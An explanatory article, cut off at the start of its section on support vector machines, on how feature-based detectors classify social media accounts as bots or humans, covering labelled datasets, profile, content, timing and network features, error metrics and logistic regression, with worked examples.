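# Feature-based social media bot detection: how the classifiers work and why sophisticated bots can evade them

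## What a feature-based bot detector does

A feature-based bot detector is a program that estimates whether a person or software runs a social media account. It describes the account with a list of numbers, called features, such as the account's age in days or the share of its posts that contain links. A classifier, a statistical model trained on thousands of accounts labeled "bot" or "human", then uses those numbers to calculate a score. Researchers have built detectors this way since about 2010, mostly for Twitter (now X), and many published claims about how much of an election debate came from bots rely on these scores.

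### What counts as a bot

Researchers don't agree on how to define a social bot. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015) defines it as an algorithm that posts and interacts with people while imitating them, possibly to change their behavior. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) defines it more broadly as an account "controlled in part by software". A suitable definition for detection falls between these two and covers any account run wholly or largely by software, whether or not it pretends to be a person or does harm.

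Many bots are harmless. Some collect news stories into a feed, and companies use others to answer customers' questions. But even these kinds of bots can cause harm. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, false accusations circulated widely on Twitter, which Ferrara and colleagues attributed mostly to bots that retweeted posts without checking the source.

Other operators build bots to deceive. During the 2010 US midterm elections, bots supported some candidates and smeared their opponents with thousands of tweets linking to fake news sites. Another campaign faked a lively discussion about an obscure tech company called Cynk. Automatic trading programs reacted by buying its stock, and the company's market value rose 200-fold to $5 billion before trading stopped. *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns* (Akhtar, Ikram and colleagues, 2023) lists ten types of bots, including bots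 that only inflate follower counts, bots that clone real users' profiles, and "trigger bots", which stay inactive until someone posts a keyword, such as the name of a cryptocurrency wallet, and then try to obtain the wallet's recovery phrase.

Many accounts fit neither label. Akhtar and colleagues call partly automated accounts cyborgs, and give the example of a celebrity whose scheduling software publishes posts at set times. Organisations' accounts are also hard to classify, since a newspaper's account may be run by six editors and an automatic feed. A person paid to spread propaganda by hand is not a bot, however harmful the propaganda is. A detector with only two classes still assigns each of these accounts to one of them, based on how people labelled its training data.

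This fuzziness is one reason estimates of the bot population vary so much. Akhtar and colleagues give a range of 5% to 25% of Twitter accounts, and Rodič (2025), in *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, cites an estimate of 9% to 15%. Rodič also reports a much-cited finding that, among accounts that shared articles from low-credibility sources, the 6% classified as bots sent 31% of the tweets linking to such articles. Figures like these come from detectors, so they include the detectors' mistakes.

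### One account, from profile to verdict

A hypothetical account is 40 days old and has posted 1,200 times, with links in 900 of those posts. It follows 2,000 accounts and has 50 followers. Its longest gap between posts, day or night, is two hours.

The detector turns this into numbers: an age of 40 days, 30 posts a day, a link share of 0.75, 0.025 followers for each account followed, and a longest gap of two hours. A real system computes many more. Ferrara and colleagues sort the usual features into six classes: the account's profile data, its contacts, the timing of its posts, the language of the posts, their emotional tone, and the networks that retweets and mentions form around it.

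The classifier scores the account using only this list of feature values. A score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 ranks the account as more bot-like than accounts with lower scores, but it shouldn't be read as an 83% chance that the account is a bot unless someone has checked that the scores behave like probabilities. The detector's user chooses a threshold, the score above which an account counts as a bot. This account would be classified as a bot at a threshold of 0.5 but as human at 0.9.

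The documentation for Botometer, the best-known public detector, includes real scores in its sample output (Observatory on Social Media, *Botometer X Python API*, 2024). Botometer's own Twitter account scores 0.09, and the account of the Observatory, the Indiana University centre that makes the tool, scores 0.21. Both accounts belong to organisations, but Botometer would classify them as human at any ordinary threshold.

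The effect of a bot verdict depends on who runs the detector. A researcher adds the account to a count of bots, while a platform may suspend it. Ferrara and colleagues therefore regard wrongly flagging a human as the worst kind of error, because a company would rather miss a bot than lock out a customer. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a milder response: X now asks suspect accounts to send a selfie video or pass a Face ID or Touch ID check, and it plans to accept a hand wave at the camera. A wrongly flagged person then loses only about a minute, so a platform can set a lower threshold for flagging accounts.

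### Training and testing

Training adjusts the classifier's internal settings until its scores match the labels on a set of example accounts as closely as possible. A good match on those examples proves little, because a flexible enough model can memorise them. Researchers therefore set some labelled accounts aside before training and measure performance only on this held-out test set. They must also avoid using the test accounts to choose features or a threshold, because that is in effect training on them.

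Setting accounts aside for testing leaves fewer for training, and a single split can make a detector look better than it is by chance. Cross-validation addresses both problems. With 30,000 labelled accounts, a researcher might divide them at random into ten groups of 3,000, train on nine groups, test on the tenth, and repeat until each group has served once as the test. Papers usually report the average of the ten results. Because all ten groups come from the same collection, this average only estimates how well the detector will do on similar accounts.

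### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector judges 1,000 test accounts, of which 100 are bots.

| | Flagged as bot | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a bot | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Really a human | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Nearly all the measures in the literature come from these four inner cells.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or detection rate: share of bots flagged | 80 ÷ 100 | 0.80 |
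| Precision: share of flagged accounts that are bots | 80 ÷ 125 | 0.64 |
| False positive rate: share of humans flagged | 45 ÷ 900 | 0.05 |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 ÷ (0.64 + 0.80) | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy: average of the shares of bots and of humans judged correctly | (0.80 + 0.95) ÷ 2 | 0.875 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | (80 × 855 − 45 × 20) ÷ √(125 × 100 × 900 × 875) | 0.68 |

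The table omits plain accuracy because it is misleading when most accounts are human. This detector classifies 935 of 1,000 accounts correctly, but a program that labels every account human would get 900 right. That program's balanced accuracy is 0.5, the value for pure chance. Precision depends heavily on how common bots are among the accounts tested.

The Matthews coefficient measures the correlation between the detector's verdicts and the labels. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance, and unlike F1 it includes the 855 humans whom the detector correctly left alone. It can still disagree with the other measures. If the user raises the threshold so that the detector catches only 60 bots but wrongly flags only 9 people, F1 stays at 0.71, balanced accuracy drops to about 0.80, and the Matthews coefficient rises slightly to 0.70. Whether the new threshold is better depends on how much harm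 a missed bot does compared with a wrongly flagged human, which none of these measures takes into account.

The AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure that does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. For example, if three bots score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three humans score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the bot scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUC ranks accounts well, but a particular threshold may still give unacceptable results, especially if it was chosen on another dataset.

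### From spam filters to Botometer

The method grew out of spam filtering. Around 2010 researchers began to train standard classifiers on Twitter accounts that pushed spam. The early targets were easy to detect because crude bots posted so much. Labelled examples were harder to find, so in 2011 James Caverlee's team at Texas A&M University set up decoy accounts that tweeted gibberish no human would want to read. The decoys still attracted many followers, and on inspection the suspicious ones turned out to be bots that followed strangers indiscriminately to grow their own networks.

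A group at Indiana University used the resulting dataset, with about 15,000 accounts of each class, to train BotOrNot, which it released in 2014. According to Ferrara and colleagues, it was the first publicly available bot detector for Twitter. The group later renamed it Botometer and rebuilt it several times. The fourth version, from 2020, combined several specialised classifiers to handle new kinds of bot. In 2021 the Observatory on Social Media reported more than 41 million automated requests in six months, apparently for Botometer alone.

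Botometer depended on free access to Twitter's API, the interface through which outside programs request data. It fetched an account's posts through the API and scored them immediately. Twitter announced in February 2023 that free access would end on the 9th, according to Popular Science's *Twitter’s latest bad idea will kill vital research and fun bot accounts*. An opinion piece in The Hill that year cited a researchers' coalition as saying that the cheap replacement plan provided 0.3% of the data that had previously been free in a single day.

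Since June 2024, Botometer X, the version of Botometer for X, has returned archived scores that the Observatory calculated from data collected before June 2023. Accounts created after June 2023 have no archived score, and accounts that have since changed hands keep their old one. The scores come from a smaller model, BotometerLite, and Indiana University's *Botometer V4* warns that its results differ from the full tool's because the features, algorithm and training data all differ. Users can still calculate new scores if they supply the account data themselves, according to Indiana University's catalogue entry *Botometer Pro Api*. BotAmp and BotSlayer, two sister tools for measuring bot amplification, are unavailable.

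Live scoring has moved from Twitter to Bluesky. *New OSoMe tools* (2026), an October post by the Observatory on Social Media, introduced Botometer Blue, which scores Bluesky accounts from their profile data with a model similar to the old Twitter one. A second number, the "slop score", estimates how closely an account's recent posts resemble the output of AI-driven bots. The Observatory presents both scores as signals of automation and says they are not definitive classifications.

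### Who can still get the data

Outsiders who want to build a new bot detector for X must now pay for data unless their app qualifies as a public utility (Roboin, *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued*, 2026). Until this year, developers chose between flat plans at $200 and $5,000 (Duong, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, 2026). X now charges for each item fetched, and pay-per-use customers can read at most 3 million posts a month before they need an enterprise contract.

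European law gives researchers another route to platform data, though a slow one. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges very large platforms to share public data with eligible researchers, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the act. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, attribute €40 million of the fine to failures on researcher access, saying that X read the eligibility rules too narrowly, handled applications badly, kept quotas small and barred researchers from collecting data on their own. Under the plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X must provide the data free of charge and has until mid-January 2027 to comply, after which there will be an outside audit. The EU's advisory board of national regulators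 judged the plan insufficient. The US government has said it will join the effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Access to a platform's research interface may not give researchers complete data. Bekavac and Palmieri compared what users saw on Instagram and TikTok during two election campaigns with what the platforms' research interfaces returned. Instagram's follower minimum alone excluded 49% of the posts users had seen. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. Bot detectors need examples of rule-breaking accounts, and a classifier trained without them would learn mainly about the bots that platforms had failed to remove.

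That makes it hard to interpret a detector's failures. Suppose recall is 0.80 on held-out accounts and 0.30 on a collection gathered two years later. The bots may have changed. Ferrara and colleagues were already describing bots that fill in their profiles with material from the web and post on a human daily rhythm, and an operator who knows that detectors look at timing has a reason to do this. But the detector may also never have been trained on accounts of that sort. Caverlee's decoys could only catch bots that followed strangers at random, so a bot that chose its contacts with care would have been absent from the 2011 training data even if its operator had done nothing to avoid detection. The drop in recall doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but they have different remedies. If the bots changed, the detector needs features that are harder to fake. If the training data missed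 them, it needs a broader set of labelled accounts.

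## Collecting labelled accounts and computing their features

No platform publishes a list of its bots, so researchers have to find examples themselves, and where they look determines which bots end up in the training data. They also have to choose which features to compute.

### Where the labels come from

Caverlee's team gathered the oldest of the widely used collections with decoy accounts, also called social honeypots. *Seven Months with the Devils* (Lee, Eoff and Caverlee, 2011) describes how 60 decoys drew in about 36,000 suspects over seven months. The team took contact with a decoy as evidence that an account was a spammer. Twitter's own enforcement partly supports this, since it later suspended 23% of the suspects that the team kept, on average 18 days after a decoy had caught them. Many of the others were fairly subtle. Some promoted online businesses between polite greetings, while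 "friend infiltrators" collected followers who followed back out of courtesy, and only then began to spam.

Decoys miss any bot that leaves strangers alone, and which spammers they attract depends on how they behave. Yang, Zhang and Gu (2014), in *A Taste of Tweets*, gave 96 decoys 24 patterns of behavior, such as tweeting about sport or following famous entertainers, and caught about 600 spam accounts in five months. Ten new decoys that copied the most successful patterns trapped spammers about 26 times faster than traditional decoys. The spammers chose targets by topic, so a set of decoys mostly samples spammers interested in what the decoys post.

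Accounts can be labelled by checking the links they post against a blacklist of malicious sites. In *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2013) crawled about 486,000 accounts and checked the links in each account's 40 latest posts against Google's list of dangerous sites. They also opened the links in a browser inside a virtual machine to see whether the pages tampered with files or processes. They found 2,933 accounts in which more than 10% of posts carried a malicious link, and after several days of reading they confirmed 2,060 as spammers. They deliberately left out ordinary advertisers. The method also misses bots that post harmless links or none, and Yang, Zhang and Gu note that blacklists are slow to add new malicious links.

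Labels can also come from the platform's own suspensions. *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier and colleagues, 2011) identified 1.1 million accounts that Twitter had suspended over seven months, far more than anyone could label by hand. But a detector trained on suspended accounts learns to repeat Twitter's decisions, including its mistakes, because any bot that Twitter missed is labelled human.

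For *Fame for sale* (2015), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues ordered 1,000 Twitter followers from each of three websites in April 2013, for $13 to $19 per order. Two of the sellers delivered more than they had promised, and Twitter suspended 155 of the third seller's accounts almost immediately, which left 3,351. Because the team bought these accounts as fakes, nobody has to judge whether they are fake. However, they come only from sellers found through an ordinary web search, and they do little except follow people. The team collected about 60 posts from the average fake in its final dataset, compared with about 1,350 from the average human.

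Researchers also need accounts labelled as human. Cresci's team opened an account called @TheFakeProject with the motto "Follow me only if you are NOT a fake" and sent each of its 574 followers a CAPTCHA, which 469 of them solved. To include people who hadn't volunteered, the team also sampled 1,488 accounts that had used a hashtag about Italy's 2013 election. Two sociologists spent about two months checking these accounts and judged 1,481 to be human. The team discarded any account without a biography or a profile picture, so this sample excludes the many real people who leave those blank.

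To cover a wider range of bots, researchers also ask people to label accounts by hand. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, started with about 14 million active English-language accounts, scored them with a classifier trained on the decoy data, and picked 300 at random from each tenth of the ranking. The team and four volunteers then labelled these 3,000 accounts as human, bot or undecided, using examples rather than fixed rules and spending a little over half a minute on each. Two people who looked at the same account agreed 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement, was only 0.41.

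The hand labels are noisy, because a bot that can pass for a person for half a minute is labelled human. The sample also excluded accounts with fewer than 90 posts in three months, so it missed bots that rarely post. Still, annotators found a kind of bot that the decoys hadn't caught. When the team scored both groups with a classifier trained on a mixture of the two, most decoy-caught bots scored around 0.9 and most hand-labelled ones around 0.6.

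Crowdsourcing spreads the labelling over more people. TwiBot-20 is a 2020 dataset of 6,589 bots and 5,237 humans from politics, business, entertainment and sport. Five crowd workers judged each account, according to *Exploring social bots* (Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). Using five judgements corrects for one worker's careless mistake, but it doesn't help when a bot fools most people.

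The website Botwiki lists bots that openly say they are automated. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) took 698 active Twitter bots from it for *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*. These labels are among the most reliable available, but a detector learns little from such bots about those that pretend to be people. For human examples, the team added 1,987 accounts that Twitter had verified. They reset the "verified" flag to false on these accounts because otherwise the classifier could have separated the two groups by that flag alone.

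Researchers can also label accounts by coordination. Yang and Varol's team assembled its largest group from 42,446 accounts in the 2018 US midterm debate whose creation and posting times lined up suspiciously. The team left another collection, whose bots had nearly matching timelines of posts about stocks, out of its training experiments because features that describe one account at a time can't capture coordination. The same difficulty arises with social spambots, which have complete profiles and ordinary-looking posts and only occasionally promote something, often together.

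In all, the team gathered 14 datasets with 94,124 bots and 43,396 humans, and 45% of the bots come from that midterm collection. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020), a review of the field, still lists missing or ambiguous labels and outdated datasets among the open problems. Flaws in the labels can make a detector look much better than it is.

Training sets also tend to contain a much larger share of bots than a real platform does. Cresci and colleagues varied the share of fake accounts from 5% to 95%, got their best cross-validation results with equal halves, and cut their fake accounts to 1,950 to match the number of human ones. The scores of a classifier trained this way reflect a population in which half the accounts are bots. On a platform where one in ten is a bot, those scores are too high, so the classifier's user needs a higher threshold.

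### Profile and account history

Two invented accounts, H and B, serve as examples. H belongs to a human. It is 2,400 days old, has 300 followers, follows 250 accounts and posts 4 times a day, with a link in 10% of its posts. B is a bot. It is 200 days old, has 50 followers, follows 1,000 accounts and posts 40 times a day, with a link in 80% of its posts.

Profile features are the easiest to collect. Every tweet from Twitter arrived with a copy of its author's profile, so researchers could score the author without requesting more data. Yang, Varol and colleagues built a detector from 20 such features. Twitter's limits allowed one user to look up 8.6 million profiles a day, but to collect the recent posts and mentions that Botometer needed for only 43,200 accounts a day.

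The best-known profile feature is the following-to-follower ratio, which is the number of accounts an account follows divided by the number that follow it. H has a ratio of 250 ÷ 300 = 0.83 and B has 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20. A bot can follow as many accounts as the platform allows, but it can't make them follow back, so its ratio tends to be high. In Cresci's data, purchased fake accounts followed about 450 accounts on average and had 18 followers, while humans followed 470 and had 916.

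The ratio is infinite for an account with no followers, so programmers usually divide by 1 instead. A variant called reputation avoids this problem for any account with at least one connection. It equals followers ÷ (followers + following) and falls between 0 and 1. H scores 0.55 and B scores 0.05.

Bloggers and marketing firms have tried to use features like these as fixed rules, with poor results. One firm's checker treated a ratio of 50 or more as a warning sign, and B's ratio is below that. Cresci and colleagues tested a published list of 22 rules that gave an account points for traits such as a biography, at least 30 followers or a post sent from an iPhone. The rules classified 2,889 of the 3,351 bought followers as human. Nobody had fitted the points to labelled data, and many of the rules give points for things a fake account can easily have.

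Account age is easy to compute but harder to interpret. Lopez-Joya and colleagues suggest that bots were rarer in Twitter's early years, so an old account is more likely to be human. But an account's recorded age also depends on when researchers collected the data. Yang, Varol and colleagues found that including age made their detector less accurate, and used it only to calculate rates, such as followers gained per hour.

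Handles carry information because software often generates them. The simplest feature counts digits: "maria_lopez" has none and "jkx83920174" has eight. People add digits too when the name they want is taken, so the count is weak evidence by itself. Yang and Varol's team also measured how ordinary a handle's letter sequences are. From more than 2 million handles, they estimated the probability p of each of the 3,969 possible pairs of neighboring characters. A handle with n characters contains n − 1 pairs, and its likelihood is the geometric mean

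(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ₋₁)^(1/(n−1)).

Random strings contain rare pairs and score low. The root keeps long handles from scoring low merely because they multiply more probabilities together.

Other profile features record whether the owner changed the default settings. Lopez-Joya's team sorted profile colors into default, common and uncommon, expecting real people to personalise their accounts more than bots do. The team found these features useful on its datasets.

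### Content

Spammers usually need people to click through to another site, so they can't easily avoid putting links in a large share of their posts. A related feature counts distinct links, since a bot may link to the same page repeatedly.

Bots that advertise something also repeat themselves. To measure this, a program turns each post into a list of word counts and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of posts:

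similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|).

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two counts for each word, and the bottom adjusts for length. "Win a free phone now" and "Win a free laptop now" share four of their five words, so their similarity is 4 ÷ (√5 × √5) = 0.8. Two posts with no words in common score 0. The feature is the average similarity over all pairs of posts, so 200 posts require 19,900 comparisons.

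Yang, Harkreader and Gu added features based on the program that sent each post. Running many spam accounts by hand is expensive, and Twitter's data marked posts from unregistered software as coming from the "API". They therefore computed the share of an account's posts that came through the API, and the link share and similarity of those posts alone. A bot that mixes automated adverts with harmless posts typed on the website lowers its overall link share, but not the link share or similarity of its API posts.

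Other features describe the language of the posts. Varol and colleagues counted parts of speech and emoticons and used word lists to estimate how happy or excited the posts sound. Lopez-Joya's team included stretched words such as "sooo". The fake followers in Cresci's 2015 data used these words less often than the humans did.

### Timing

The daily posting rate is total posts divided by the account's age in days. A program can post without breaks, so a very high rate suggests automation. A low rate is much weaker evidence that an account is human. Latah (2019) reports in *The Art of Social Bots* that the bots caught by decoys in Lee's study averaged only about four posts a day, the same rate as H.

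Researchers approximate an account's following rate the same way, dividing the number of accounts it follows by its age in days, because Twitter didn't disclose when one account followed another. H has followed an average of 0.1 accounts a day over its lifetime, and B has followed 5.

Rates ignore rhythm, which shows up in the gaps between posts. Entropy measures how spread out the gaps are. The program sorts the gaps into ranges, such as under an hour or one to four hours, finds the share pᵢ that falls in each range, and computes

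entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A script that posts every ten minutes has all the gaps between its posts in one range, so their entropy is 0. If half of a person's gaps are under an hour, a quarter are between one and four hours, an eighth are between four and twelve, and an eighth are longer, the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. The value depends on how the researcher chooses the ranges, and a script with random delays can score as high as a person.

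Varol and colleagues computed entropy along with seven other statistics of the gaps: minimum, maximum, median, mean, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). They did the same for many other quantities, such as the ages and follower counts of the people an account interacted with. This turned a few dozen basic measurements into 1,150 features.

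### The follow network

An operator controls what a bot does but has much less control over the accounts connected to it. Yang, Harkreader and Gu based several features on this difference.

Reciprocity is the share of followed accounts that follow back. In one study, it was below 0.2 for about 70% of spammers but also for about 50% of all accounts collected, so it only weakly separates spammers from other accounts.

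The local clustering coefficient is the share of possible links between an account's neighbors that exist. With k neighbors and e links between them, it equals 2e ÷ (k(k − 1)). Four neighbors could form six links, so three links give 0.5. A person's friends and colleagues often follow one another, while the strangers that a spammer follows usually don't. As a result, a spammer tends to lie on many of the shortest paths between accounts that have no other connection. Betweenness centrality measures this as the share of shortest paths between two other accounts that run through the account, averaged over all such pairs.

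The team also divided the number of accounts a user follows by the median follower count of those accounts. Someone who follows 1,000 accounts with a median of 100 followers scores 10, while someone who follows 200 accounts with a median of 1,000 scores 0.2. Because the feature uses the median, a spammer can't lower the score much by following a few celebrities. Features vary greatly in how hard they are for a bot operator to fake, and network features are generally among the harder ones.

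Network features take researchers a lot of work to compute because they require data on every neighbor of an account. Many public datasets contain no network data, which is partly why Lopez-Joya's team left these features out. The team compared the remaining families by training classifiers on account features alone, on content features alone (including posting patterns), and on both. The table shows the share of accounts each version classified correctly. The Cresci-2015 dataset contains the purchased followers and verified humans, and Cresci-2017 adds simple spambots and social spambots.

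| Features used | Cresci-2015 | Cresci-2017 | TwiBot-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account only | 98.8% | 99.1% | 76.8% |
| Content only | 98.7% | 94.1% | 68.3% |
| Both | 99.6% | 99.4% | 85.4% |

On the two older datasets, account features or content features alone are nearly enough to identify bots, so those datasets are little help in determining which features matter. TwiBot-20 is harder. Labelling every account in it a bot would be 56% accurate, and content features alone are only 12 points more accurate than that. But adding them to the account features improves accuracy by almost nine points, so the two families carry partly different information.

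### Preparing the numbers

Counts on social media vary widely. One account may have 50 followers and another 5 million, and on the raw scale a gap that large makes ordinary differences look negligible. Taking the base-10 logarithm turns these counts into 1.7 and 6.7, so that each step of 1 means ten times as many. Logarithms also treat ratios symmetrically, so a following-to-follower ratio of 20 becomes 1.30 and a ratio of 1/20 becomes −1.30. Since zero has no logarithm, programmers commonly add 1 to a count first.

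Features also come in different units. H and B differ by 2,200 days in age but by only 0.7 in link share. A classifier that compares accounts by distance would depend almost entirely on age, and measuring age in years would still leave a gap of about 6. Researchers usually correct for this by standardising each feature, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from the training accounts alone.

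Some feature values are missing. An account that has never posted has no link share, since 0 ÷ 0 is undefined, and entering 0 would make it look like a person who posts often but never links. A common solution is to fill the gap with the median and add a second feature that records whether the value was missing. This can cause problems when values are missing for only one class. Lopez-Joya's team notes that Cresci-2017 includes no posts for three groups of simple spambots, so a classifier could identify those accounts as bots from the second feature alone.

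Some fields may also be unavailable. In 2019 Twitter stopped providing the setting that showed whether a user had turned on location, so Yang, Varol and colleagues had to drop that feature, although it had been useful. TwiBot-20 stores posts as plain text, so researchers can't compute the time between them. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) treats such differences between datasets as one obstacle to using a detector on accounts from a new source.

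### What an average hides

B's rate of 40 posts a day could mean one post every 36 minutes around the clock, or 1,200 posts on one day each month and none on the other days. Many human accounts are also sold. Suppose H's owner sells the account and the buyer posts 40 times a day for a month, with links in 80% of the posts. The lifetime rate rises only from 4 posts a day to 4.4, and the link share from 10% to 18%, so the account still looks much as it did before the sale.

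Looking only at recent posts would expose the buyer, but it would make the features noisier. Varol's team used at most the latest 200 posts and acknowledged this problem. For H, 200 posts cover 50 days, but for B they cover only five, and those days may be unusual.

Researchers can preserve some of the order of events in an account's history by writing it as a string of letters, with, say, A for an original post, C for a reply and T for a retweet, and then compressing the string as a zip program would. A routine such as ATATATAT compresses much more than an irregular history. Lopez-Joya and colleagues found at least one measure of this kind among the top features in all three of their datasets. These measures need a long history, because with few posts the strings of bots and humans compress to about the same size.

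### H and B as four numbers

A small detector might use only four features, one each for the follow ratio, posting rate, links and age.

| Feature | Calculation | H | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow ratio | log₁₀(following ÷ followers) | −0.08 | 1.30 |
| Posting rate | log₁₀(posts per day) | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Link share | posts with links ÷ posts | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Age in years | days ÷ 365 | 6.58 | 0.55 |

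The classifier receives H as (−0.08, 0.60, 0.10, 6.58) and B as (1.30, 1.60, 0.80, 0.55). These two are easy to tell apart because B looks more like a bot than H on all four features. A newspaper's account might post as often as B, with a link in every post, yet be older than H and have far more followers than accounts it follows. Its label depends on how the classifier weighs the four features.

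## Logistic regression, support vector machines, nearest neighbours and neural networks

The simplest way to combine the four features is to multiply each one by a fixed weight and add the products. Logistic regression turns that sum into a probability. A support vector machine also uses a weighted sum but chooses the weights by a different rule. A nearest-neighbours classifier has no weights and looks up the most similar labelled accounts, while a neural network feeds several weighted sums into another one. Bot researchers have tried all of these. Rodič cites a review of 105 papers in which no algorithm was always best, because the ranking changed with the size of the dataset and the choice of features.

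### Logistic regression

The model has one weight for each feature, plus a constant. It computes

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the x's are the account's feature values, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A positive weight means that a higher value makes the account look more like a bot. The table uses invented weights and a constant of −1.0 to score H and B.

| Feature | Weight | H: value | H: product | B: value | B: product |
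|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow ratio | 1.5 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 1.30 | 1.95 |
| Posting rate | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Link share | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Age in years | −0.4 | 6.58 | −2.63 | 0.55 | −0.22 |
| Constant | | | −1.00 | | −1.00 |
| Sum z | | | −2.95 | | 3.93 |

The logistic function then converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

A sum of 0 gives a bot probability of 0.5. H's sum of −2.95 gives 0.05 and B's sum of 3.93 gives 0.98, so the model classifies H as human and B as a bot at any ordinary threshold.

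The same weights can be applied to the newspaper that posts 40 times a day with a link in every post. Suppose its account is ten years old, follows 500 accounts and has 500,000 followers. Its follow ratio is −3 on the log scale and its sum is −5.9, which gives a bot probability of 0.003, because its age and followers outweigh its links. A local paper that joined six months ago and has as many followers as accounts it follows lacks those advantages, so its sum is 2.4 and its bot probability is 0.92.

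The odds are the probability of "bot" divided by the probability of "human", and adding 1 to a feature with weight w multiplies them by e^w. With these weights, every extra year of age multiplies the odds by e^(−0.4), or 0.67, and a follow ratio ten times higher multiplies them by e^1.5, or about 4.5. This makes the model easy to interpret but also limits it, because a high link share raises the odds by the same factor for a spammer and a newspaper. A researcher who wants links to count only when an account has few followers has to add that combination by hand as an extra feature.

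#### Fitting the weights

During training, a program searches for weights that give high probabilities to accounts labelled as bots and low ones to accounts labelled as humans. It measures the mismatch with the log loss, which is −ln(p) for a bot and −ln(1 − p) for a human. Account B, with a probability of 0.98, adds 0.02 to the total loss. If an annotator had labelled B human by mistake, it would add 3.95, about 200 times as much, so a few wrong labels on obvious accounts can change the weights substantially.

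The program lowers the loss by gradient descent. It starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly moves each one a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. For a single account, the slope of the loss for a given weight is (p − y) × x, where p is the account's score, y is 1 for a bot and 0 for a human, and x is the value of the feature that the weight multiplies. A bot with a link share of 0.8 and a current score of 0.4 gives a slope of (0.4 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.48, so a step size of 0.1 raises the link weight by 0.048.

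Without a constraint, this procedure can keep increasing the weights indefinitely. If H and B were the only training accounts, doubling every weight and the constant would move their sums to −5.90 and 7.86 and lower the loss, and each further doubling would lower it again. The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum separates the two classes perfectly, which is common with hundreds of features and few accounts. Regularisation prevents this by adding a penalty for large weights to the loss. The usual penalty, called L2 or ridge, is a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. The L1 penalty uses their absolute values instead and sets many weights to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model.

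The strength of the penalty is the main setting a researcher has to choose, usually by cross-validation. Many programs express it as a number C, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. The features need similar scales because the penalty treats all weights alike. Otherwise, it would hardly restrict a feature measured in thousands, which needs only a tiny weight to have a large effect.

The constant depends on how common bots are in the training data, so adjusting it can correct the inflated scores that come from training on equal numbers of bots and humans. If one in ten accounts on the platform is a bot, the researcher adds ln(1/9), or −2.20, to the constant. This lowers B's sum to 1.73 and its probability to 0.85. The correction assumes that bots and humans each look the same on the platform as in the training data.

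#### Two detectors built on it

*On Profiling Bots in Social Media* (Oentaryo, Murdopo and colleagues, 2016) used logistic regression to tell humans from three kinds of bot on Twitter in Singapore. Broadcast bots publish news or job offers, consumption bots gather content such as horoscopes for their owner, and spam bots post malicious or irrelevant content. Four volunteers labelled 1,613 accounts, of which 1,024 were human and only 105 were spam bots. To keep the model from neglecting the rare classes, the team weighted each account's loss by the inverse of its class's size, so a mistake on a spam bot counted about ten times as much as one on a human.

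In ten-fold cross-validation, logistic regression reached an average F1 of 0.823 across the four classes. A support vector machine came within 0.002 of that, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.771. Spam bots were the hardest class for all three. The team also ran the model on the 158,111 unlabelled accounts and inspected the 50 with the highest probability for each kind of bot. Its label was correct for 48 of the 50 supposed consumption bots but only 23 of the 50 supposed spam bots.

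The fitted weights showed which features had driven these scores. Posting through blogging tools such as WordPress pointed to a broadcast bot, and posting through Twitter's own website or phone apps pointed to a human. Interpreting weights this way is most reliable for features that overlap little with the others. When two features carry nearly the same information, as several of the team's measures of posting times probably do, training can split the weight between them almost arbitrarily.

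*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) tested classifiers on 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017–18. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty reached an AUC of 0.951 using 24 features of the profile and account history, but only 0.719 using 12 features of the biography and one sample post. A random forest did better on both sets, with a much larger lead on the text features, where it reached 0.830. One likely reason is that the chance of an account being a bot doesn't rise or fall steadily with the length of a post or the number of hashtags, as logistic regression assumes. The sample also made the account features look strong, since 46% of the humans had Twitter's verified badge and only 1% of the bots did.

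### Support vector machines

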